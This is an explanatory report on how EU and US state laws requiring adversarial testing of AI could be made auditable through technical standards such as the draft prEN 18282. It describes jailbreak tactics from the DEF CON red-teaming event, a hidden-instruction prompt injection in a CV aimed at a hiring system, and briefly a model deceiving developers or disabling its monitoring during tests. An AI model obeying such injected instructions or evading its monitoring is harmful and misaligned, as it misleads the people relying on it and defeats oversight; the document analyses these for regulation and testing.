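# Turning legal duties of adversarial AI testing into auditable technical standards

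## What adversarial testing, standards and audits are

Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs or conditions that make an AI system fail or do harm. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, now require AI developers to do it. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Such laws seldom specify how much testing is enough, who should do it or what counts as a failed test. Technical standards can supply that detail by turning a general duty into requirements that somebody else can check. In an audit, a person checks the developer's evidence against each requirement in the standard.

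### A simple case, and how other kinds of test differ

In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the challenges in its article *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*. One was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number.

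A tester who asks for the card number outright will probably be refused. The tester then pretends to be the cardholder, asks for the digits one at a time, or requests a short story in which a shop assistant reads the number aloud, choosing each new attempt based on the model's last answer. A failed attempt shows only that this approach did not work on this occasion.

A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every system and counts the good answers. A benchmark for card numbers might consist of 200 written requests, scored by the share that the model refuses. Anyone can repeat the test and use it to compare models, but the score doesn't show how a model would respond to a request outside those 200. Penetration testing is part of conventional computer security. A penetration tester trying to get the same card number would look for a badly configured server or an open database, and might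 never talk to the model.

Red teaming is adversarial testing, usually open-ended, in which people or programs play an opponent. The DEF CON event was red teaming in this sense. Adversarial testing is the wider term and also includes, for example, using a program to make tiny changes to thousands of photographs and count how often an image classifier then mislabels them. Official definitions of red teaming can be looser. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", one that often takes place under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Because this definition doesn't mention an opponent, it would, read literally, cover a good deal of ordinary quality control.

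### Where the practice came from, and why the words slide

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up formal red teams with the broader job of arguing against the prevailing view.

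Machine learning researchers came to the subject separately, when they found that slightly altering an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, could make a trained model misclassify it. They call such inputs adversarial examples. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field has studied them in image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness.

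Several fields were therefore already using this vocabulary when chatbots arrived. To a security engineer, a red team imitates a realistic attacker with a definite goal, such as getting into a network, and the concern is mostly harm to the organisation that owns the network. An AI safety team is concerned with harm the system does to people, which often involves no attacker, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager. Some safety teams also treat the model itself as a possible adversary, in case it acts in ways its developers never intended.

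Published work on security red teams barely overlaps with published work on AI red teams. Working from an earlier review, Sinha and colleagues compared 69 papers on security red teams with 99 on AI red teams. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the security papers did. None of the AI papers reported the first stages of a security engagement, such as agreeing the terms and scanning the target.

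What happens after the test also differs. Security engineers can often fix a flaw with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Such a flaw may remain, with other safeguards around it, and an auditor who expects every flaw to be fixed will misread an accurate record.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of the security profession because, they argue, attackers target the weakest point, whether that is a model or a server. Opponents think AI is different enough to need its own reporting centres and bounty schemes, and fear that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is meant to question a whole project, including whether to build the system at all, but that AI developers have reduced it to a search for bad outputs from a finished model.

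The drafter of a standard doesn't have to settle what red teaming means in general, but does have to choose a definition and write it down. After the DEF CON event, CSET warned that a testing requirement without a common definition of red teaming would be wide open to interpretation. One provider (the party that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name) could meet such a requirement by having people type prompts for a week, while another could meet it by attacking its own servers.

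### From law to certificate

The European Union has an unusually formal chain from law to certificate. Since 1985 its product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The EU's legislators pass the law. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, or safety parts of regulated products.
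2. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. For AI the request went to two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and again in amended form in 2025.
3. A committee of experts drafts the standard. At the enquiry stage national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, and other interested parties can send in comments.
4. The Commission reviews the finished text. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
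5. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on them.
6. The provider itself, or an outside body, carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. Where an outside body does this and is satisfied, it issues a certificate.

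A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Following one is voluntary, but the presumption of conformity makes it attractive. Adversarial testing is not one of the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards, so it has to be covered under subjects such as robustness and cybersecurity. The draft standard prEN 18282 has a chapter on testing.

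A harmonised standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard.

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that it can accept or refuse a standard but has no power to interfere with the technical content. Its officials attend the drafting meetings as observers, then judge the result against a checklist. Two items on the checklist are especially important for adversarial testing. The first is that tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The second is that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or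 resources of the company behind it, which fits adversarial testing poorly because the results depend heavily on who is testing. Even after a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### The bodies that write the documents

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write European AI standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and civil society. The share from each group is disputed. Euronews (2025) reported a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory in which companies and consultancies made up 55% of 143 members and civil society 9%. The Commission cites a later questionnaire from inside the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics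 and independents together made up more than half. Outsiders can hardly check either figure, because the committee's online platform lists each expert's national body but not their employer. The dispute has reached the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

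The international counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It was created in 2017, and ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as its secretariat. Experts again join through their country's member body. ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was the call for American experts. An ISO/IEC standard is not binding by itself, but a law or contract that refers to it can create an obligation. It is also not automatically suitable for use under European law. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, and judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duty, partly because the standard and the Act are based on different ideas of "risk".

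NIST is a US government agency, so it has no members representing countries or industries. Its staff write its documents, often with outside specialists. It is not a regulator, and private companies follow its guidance voluntarily unless a law, order or contract requires them to. Some of its most useful work is defining terms. For example, NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by criteria such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

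### How to read a standard

The verb in a standard's provision shows whether the provision is binding. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature. KAN (2015), a German commission on workplace safety and standards, points to corresponding rules at CEN and CENELEC and warns that a careless choice of verb leaves users unsure what is binding. For example, "The provider shall record every successful attack" is a requirement, but if "shall" were changed to "should", a provider could record none of them and still claim full conformity.

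Normative text is the part of a standard that describes its scope and sets out its provisions. Informative text gives background or helps the reader understand or use the document. Provisions include recommendations as well as requirements, so a normative clause that uses "should" is not binding. An informative annex that describes attack techniques does not oblige anyone to try them. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification when there is not yet enough agreement for a full standard or when the field is still changing. A technical specification can contain requirements, but a technical report cannot contain either requirements or recommendations.

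The same rules allow only objectively verifiable requirements and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "The provider shall carry out adequate adversarial testing" therefore does not qualify as a requirement, even though it uses "shall".

### Certification and accreditation

ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists testing, inspection and certification as forms of conformity assessment. Laboratories usually do the testing. Inspection is regular checking against set criteria. In certification, an independent body issues a certificate, which is a written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

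A certifier assesses the AI system or the provider's way of working, while an accreditation body assesses whether the certifier operates according to international standards. The accreditation body is usually the national one in the country where the certifier issues its certificates, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. ISO itself does not certify anyone, although the phrase "ISO certified" may suggest that it does. ISO also notes that accreditation is not generally compulsory, and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A buyer or regulator looking at a certificate therefore has to find out what requirements it covers and who, if anyone, has accredited the certifier.

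### Why adversarial testing is hard to audit

An audit checks conformity to something fixed in advance, while an adversary looks for what nobody fixed.

In the card number example, a standard could list 200 ways of asking for the number and require the model to refuse them all. Any auditor could check that, and two auditors would agree. But the adversarial test would then be a benchmark. The provider could train the model on the list, and an attacker, who can also read the standard, would start with something that is not on it. The standard could instead require testers to find any method that a determined attacker could find. That is much closer to what we want to know, but no record can prove that the testers managed it. If they report nothing, the system may be sound or they may not have thought of the right attack, and the audit file would look the same in both cases.

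The demand for reproducible tests is also hard to meet, because good red teams improvise and a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Drafters cannot simply require that no attack succeed. Where nobody knows how to remove a weakness, a skilled and honest search is likely to find something, so such a rule would favour providers who search badly.

A standard can specify what the testers know about the system, how long they have, which harms they must try to cause and what they must record, and an auditor can check all of that. A provider could still meet every one of these conditions with unskilled testers, and the Commission's objection to requirements on a company's competence makes it harder for a standard to exclude such testers.

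## What the laws demand and what they leave open

Of the AI laws in the EU, Texas, California, New York and Illinois, only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, and only for the most capable general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, readers must infer the duty from two of the Act's articles. Texas gives developers a defence if they find a violation by testing, but doesn't require them to test. The other three states require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which can commit them to a great deal of adversarial testing or hardly any.

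### General-purpose models: Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

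The article requires testing of the model, which is only one part of a product such as a chatbot. The chatbot may also have filters that block bad requests, and other companies may build the same model into products without those filters. A provider that attacks only its own chatbot has therefore run a narrower test than the article describes.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the high-impact capabilities of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under this definition, a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon probably poses a systemic risk, while one that reveals a single person's credit card number has a flaw that probably isn't systemic.

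Article 55 refers to standardised protocols as if they already existed, but in October 2026 the Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. For now, the article lets providers rely on a code of practice instead. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

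"State of the art" ties the duty to the best established practice at the time, so the duty can become stricter without any change to the law. But a provider can't tell from the phrase whose practice counts. If three leading laboratories each spend months attacking a model before release, and forty smaller companies each spend a week, either practice could be called established.

Paragraph 1(a) does not define a failed test. The provider must test the model with a view to finding and reducing risks, so a provider that tests honestly and finds a serious weakness has met the paragraph's testing requirement. Whether it may then release the model depends on a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which has no pass mark either. Paragraph 1(a) also sets no date for the testing and no interval for repeating it.

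Annex XI of the Act lists what the provider must keep on file for the authorities. For models with systemic risk, the file must include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results, including the criteria and metrics. "Where applicable", it must also include a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, so the provider can use its own staff. The annex doesn't mention the number of attempts, the testers' qualifications or the attacks that failed. An auditor could therefore learn from a complete file that there was a red team, but not how thoroughly it tested the model.

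### High-risk systems: two articles read together

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It names the attacks that a provider's measures must address, where appropriate:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training
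- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks, for instance to extract private training data
- model flaws, which the article doesn't explain

The paragraph imposes a duty to build a resilient system but doesn't mention testing. The duty to test comes from Article 9, under which tests must ensure that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 15. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system as appropriate during development, and in any event before it goes on the market or into service. The provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose.

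If a system ranks job applications, an applicant could hide a sentence in white text on a white page telling it to put them first. The provider might decide in advance that such tricks may lift an unqualified candidate into the top ten in no more than one attempt in a hundred. An auditor can check whether the provider wrote down this probabilistic threshold before testing and whether the results stayed within it.

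However, the threshold means little without a description of the attacks. If the testers paste in 500 sentences from an old blog post and two of them work, the system passes with an attack success rate of 0.4%. A patient applicant who rewrites the sentence after each rejection might succeed far more often. Article 9(8) leaves both the number and the choice of attacks to the provider.

The reference to intended purpose also causes difficulty, because an attacker uses the system for something else. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is unclear too, because an applicant has permission to upload a CV but not to manipulate the ranking with it. Reading the article to exclude that applicant would defeat its purpose, but a standard should state explicitly that such applicants are covered instead of leaving testers to decide.

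The Act's requirements for test records are more exact for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models. Annex IV requires their technical documentation to contain test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

### The Digital Omnibus and the present dates

In 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament announced its final vote on 16 June, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the Council's adoption, the last step, on 29 June. European Parliament Research gives the adoption date as 29 May, which is probably a slip for June. The regulation was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

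The dates that matter for adversarial testing are now these:

| Duty in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| New ban on systems that produce certain sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 15, high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15, high-risk systems tied to products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

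The Omnibus cites late standards and unprepared national authorities among its reasons for the delay. It does not change the wording of Articles 9, 15 and 55. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that Brussels only bought itself more time. Raposo's complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point also applies to how much testing is enough, since the articles are no clearer on that than before.

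The Omnibus changed who must meet these duties. A high-risk system is exempt until its design changes significantly if its type and model were already on the market before the relevant date, and the sale of a single unit is enough. A provider that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

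Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where product-safety law already protects people equally well, and may then limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to those products. Anyone drafting a test standard for Article 15 therefore has to account for the fact that some providers will not need it.

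### A new ban that makes testing hard to avoid

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose. A provider of a general image generator can break it too, if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

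The European Union's Digital Omnibus has no clause requiring the provider to test. But under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also consider foreseeable ways to get round the safeguards that need no significant technical modification. It is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate any of this without having somebody try to get round the safeguards.

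That last condition partly describes an attacker, and does so more usefully than anything in Article 55. It covers a user who rewords a request twenty times, but probably not an engineer who retrains the model to remove its refusals.

Testers face a legal problem too, because a successful test for child sexual abuse material produces the material. The recitals say that the ban shouldn't prevent red teaming to check compliance where national law provides a "without right" defence, which makes the act lawful for the person doing it. A testing company therefore has to look up national law before it starts.

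### The United States: a revoked order and a Texan defence

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put a definition of AI red teaming into federal policy. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) quotes the definition, which has the same loose wording about a "structured testing effort" as NIST's glossary. The order added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods usually do the work. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government, and it required NIST to write guidelines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal duty to report red-team results replaced it.

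The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has applied since 1 January 2026. It bans certain uses of AI, such as developing a system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm. A court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through one of four routes:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes there is a violation
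- "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing"
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework

For the last route, the statute names the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text or images. It also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, presents compliance with such a framework as a safe harbour in its own right. The statute's layout suggests otherwise, because it makes compliance a condition of internal review. A developer who finds a violation by red teaming therefore doesn't need to follow the NIST profile, and this clause doesn't protect a developer who follows the profile but finds no violation.

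The defence looks generous because it sets no minimum for the testing and, read literally, doesn't require the defendant to fix what the test found. A separate rule gives developers 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Each violation that can't be cured carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

The defence may seldom matter in practice, because most of the bans that apply to private companies depend on intent. If a red team gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm, that isn't a violation unless the developer meant the chatbot to do so. If the developer reads the finding and releases the chatbot unchanged, the attorney general might treat that as evidence of intent. The developer might then invoke the defence, arguing that its own testing had uncovered the violation, but the statute doesn't settle who would win.

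### California, New York and Illinois: publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois law's main duties begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely tracking the other two.

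The central duty falls on large frontier developers, which New York and Illinois define as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

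The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third parties to assess risk and the incorporation of national and international standards, but not adversarial testing. New York's list is almost the same, but the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) is slightly more demanding because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

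Developers must keep the promises they make in their frameworks. If a developer writes that an outside red team will spend six weeks on every new model, it must do that, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it did. A developer that promises only "appropriate evaluations" commits to much less, so the laws give developers a reason to leave detail out of their frameworks. Publication gives them a reason to include it, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks.

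Developers must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This summary is the closest thing to a test record in the state laws, which don't require developers to publish the full assessments. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

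Two definitions directly affect testers. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, so a team that extracts weapons advice from a model also has to check whether similar advice is publicly available. A model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk causes a reportable "critical safety incident", unless it does so during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. A red team can therefore watch a model disable its own monitoring in such a test without triggering the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California.

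The New York legislature first passed a stricter bill, which prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* observed that the meaning of "unreasonable risk" would be left to later regulation or litigation. The question became moot when the governor and the bill's sponsor agreed to replace much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

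The replacement bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), states that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary. But it lets each developer write its own framework, so the mandatory disclosures are barely standardised. A separate bill in the New York State Legislature would require regulators to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028.

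### Should these duties be vague?

Legislators have good reason to leave testing duties vague. Article 15 has to cover hiring software, exam grading and parts of medical devices, and a list of attacks that suits one of these would waste effort on another. Legislation is also slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The list of attacks in Article 15(5) is dated. It names poisoning and adversarial examples, the main concerns of researchers who studied image classifiers, but not prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. A court can interpret "inputs designed to cause a mistake" broadly enough to cover the white text in the CV, but the vaguer term "state of the art" covers it without a broad interpretation.

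The objection is that a token effort can comply. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves money. They apply it to companies that arrange to fall outside the AI Act, or into one of its lighter categories, and concede that the Act is too new for there to be much evidence of this. A weak red team would also fit their description. A provider could hire two people for three days and file a description of the exercise, and it would have conducted and documented adversarial testing. The Commission could reply that this falls short of the state of the art, but it would then have to establish what the state of the art was.

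Vague duties also put careful providers at a disadvantage. A careful provider can't find out in advance whether it has done enough, so it either overspends or accepts a legal risk it can't measure, while a careless one saves money and waits to see whether anybody complains.

Precision alone does not stop companies from evading a rule. Yew and colleagues' historical cases include a 2001 Chrysler car whose designers set the distance between the wheels so that it would count as a light truck and face looser environmental rules. To avoid an import tax on light trucks, the company then imported the cars with rear seats, as passenger cars, and removed the seats afterwards. Because those rules were exact, Chrysler could tell what it had to do to get around them. Developers would likewise meet a statutory requirement for 10,000 attack attempts by making 10,000 low-effort ones.

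The Digital Omnibus is the best evidence of the problems vague duties cause. The EU had passed broad duties, assuming that standards would supply the detail. When the standards came late, the EU postponed the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, by sixteen months. Article 55 was just as vague but still began on time, helped by the code of practice. A broad duty can evidently work if there is a second, more detailed document, and a body other than the regulated company has the final say over it and can revise it faster than a legislature can. The EU has such an arrangement, though it is slow. Under the state laws, the developer writes the second document itself, except in Texas, where nobody has to write one.

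Statutes could also be more specific where detail ages slowly. Lists of attacks go out of date quickly, but a rule that testers must sign and date their logs, as in Annex IV, fits any system and will still make sense in twenty years. The same is true of rules on who may test and which changes to a model require a new test, but legislators have mostly left those rules out as well. In the table, "open" means that the text gives no answer.

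| Text | Attacker | Effort | Coverage | Pass mark | Tester | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI | Open | "State of the art" | Systemic risks; attacks open | Open | Internal or external | Open |
| AI Act, Articles 9(8) and 15(5) | "Unauthorised third parties"; skill and access open | Open | Some attacks named, "where appropriate" | Provider sets it beforehand | Open | Before sale; no interval afterwards |
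| AI Act, new ban on sexual imagery | Someone who makes no significant technical modification | Open | Two kinds of imagery | Safeguards must "reliably prevent" it; no rate given | Open | Provider must correct known misuse; no interval |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Open | Open | Flaws and vulnerabilities | Open | Usually a dedicated red team | Open |
| Texas | Open | Open | Violations of the Texas law | Open | Open | Open |
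| California, New York, Illinois | Developer decides | Developer decides | Catastrophic risks; attacks left to developer | Developer's own thresholds | Developer describes its use of third parties | New report for each new or substantially modified model; testing left to developer |

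## High-risk systems in the EU: the draft standard and its testing chapter

For high-risk AI systems, the detail missing from Article 15(5) should eventually come from prEN 18282, a draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC titled *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. JTC 21 sent it out for enquiry in May 2026, and the catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. Clause 11 covers testing in about four pages, with headings for adversarial testing, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. The headings are free to read, but the text under them has to be bought.

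Until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, a company that sells hiring software has to work out for itself what Article 15(5) requires.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The newsletter adamleonsmith reported that CEN-CENELEC had moved its own estimated delivery date to 2026. In 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with a second request, M/613, which follows the Act as adopted.

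The Commission knew early that the drafts had problems. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against the checklist the Commission uses before citing a standard. The Commission names three main issues: how the standards fit together, their structure and scope, and the level of detail in the technical requirements, which is also the hard question for a testing clause.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that, to save time, AI standards could go straight to publication after a positive vote at enquiry. After enquiry, a European standard normally goes to a formal vote, in which the national members accept or reject the final text.

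Even so, prEN 18282 reached enquiry more than eight months late, on 7 May 2026 instead of 27 August 2025. The enquiry ran until July, but the catalogue entry gives no result and still lists the draft at the enquiry stage. A negative vote would make the January forecast hard to meet. The forecast is weak evidence that the vote was positive, though, because JTC 21 has missed its earlier dates.

If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027, it will have taken less than four years from the first request, which is faster than average for a European standard. The average is six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The original deadline gave the committee about two years to write standards for a law that legislators were still negotiating.

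### The one finished standard is about management

So far, one standard written for the AI Act has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026. A Commission decision cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

EN 18286 sets out how providers in any sector should organise themselves. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. That system must include procedures for testing before, during and after development, and specify how often the tests take place. An auditor can therefore ask for the test procedures and the schedule. But Article 17 doesn't specify which attacks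 the procedures must include, so a provider could run the same weak attacks every year, on schedule and with full documentation.

Opinions differ on how much such a standard achieves. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation and helped to write EN 18286, welcomes it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) for turning legal requirements into verifiable processes. Euronews reported in January 2025 that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, called the tendency of standards to concentrate on process potentially "unsatisfactory" because it makes outcomes harder to enforce. He added that a system could carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, and still discriminate.

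A process requirement is easy to audit, and without one there may be no record to examine. But the quality of the attacks matters most in adversarial testing, and auditors can't judge that from compliance with a management standard.

EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation, which gives a rough idea of how long the last step takes. At that pace, a standard published in January 2027 would gain its legal effect in April, seven to eight months before the duties on hiring systems begin. The Commission originally proposed to start those duties only once standards and other support tools were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But the Digital Omnibus, as adopted, fixes the dates, so the duties will begin whether or not the standard is ready.

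As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which bring the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power. It said that it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay, and that it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### How prEN 18282 works

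Under the draft, a provider first describes the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection, then identifies the vulnerabilities and threats. The provider next determines which risks are relevant, selects measures against them, and tests and documents the work.

Because the provider lists the relevant risks before testing begins, an auditor who reads only the test results can miss a risk that was never listed. Suppose the provider of a CV-ranking system decides at the start that applicants have no reason to attack it. Hidden instructions in a CV may then be left off the list, and the testers may never try them. The auditor would find this mistake several chapters before the test results, where the provider decided which risks were relevant.

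Clause 10, on measures, is the longest of the technical clauses at about twelve pages. It follows Article 15(5) closely. It covers the five classes of attack that the article names, from data poisoning to model flaws. For each class, the draft uses the article's verbs as separate headings, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. A sixth part, starting on page 35, covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, in only about a page.

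The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and networks, and refers users to other standards and established practice instead. For example, a serious problem such as finding the applicants' files in an open database would fall outside this standard.

The draft standard also has no normative references, meaning other documents that a user must follow to conform. So clause 11 can't require a provider to use a test method that ISO/IEC or anyone else has published. The clause has to describe any method it requires in its own four pages, or leave the choice of method to the provider.

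#### The four principles

The introduction sets out four principles for interpreting the document:

1. The standard applies to high-risk systems, and others can use it too.
2. It covers security risks specific to AI and complements other measures, such as human oversight, without replacing them.
3. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative that it can justify in its technical documentation.
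4. Nobody can eliminate all risk, so the standard aims at appropriate resilience and gives no guarantee against every attack.

The third principle will probably cause the most argument, but there is a good case for it. A small company that builds exam-grading software on a model it bought can't inspect the training data for poisoning, because it has never seen the data. Requiring the inspection anyway would not help the company or protect the students whose exams its software grades.

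But "reasonably attainable" has no fixed meaning. A technique may be out of reach because nobody has invented it, because the supplier won't cooperate or because it costs more than the provider wants to spend. An auditor can check that the file contains a justification, but judging whether it is a good one takes expertise and invites dispute, especially if the provider's wording obscures that its objection is cost. Under the Commission's checklist, standards should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but this principle leaves considerable room for them.

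Its legal force is also uncertain, because the third principle is in the informative introduction and uses "can" instead of "may". A strict auditor could conclude that it grants no permission. A provider could answer that, according to the same introduction, users need to interpret and apply the whole document in line with the principles. JTC 21 could settle the question by moving the exception into a numbered clause that uses "may" and lists what the justification must contain.

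### What the definitions cover

The Act describes adversarial examples broadly, as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The draft defines them more narrowly, as inputs with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that lead to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It gives the example of artificial noise that misleads an image recognition system.

This definition suits attacks on image classifiers but not the request for a short story about a shop assistant and a credit card number, which isn't a slightly altered version of anything.

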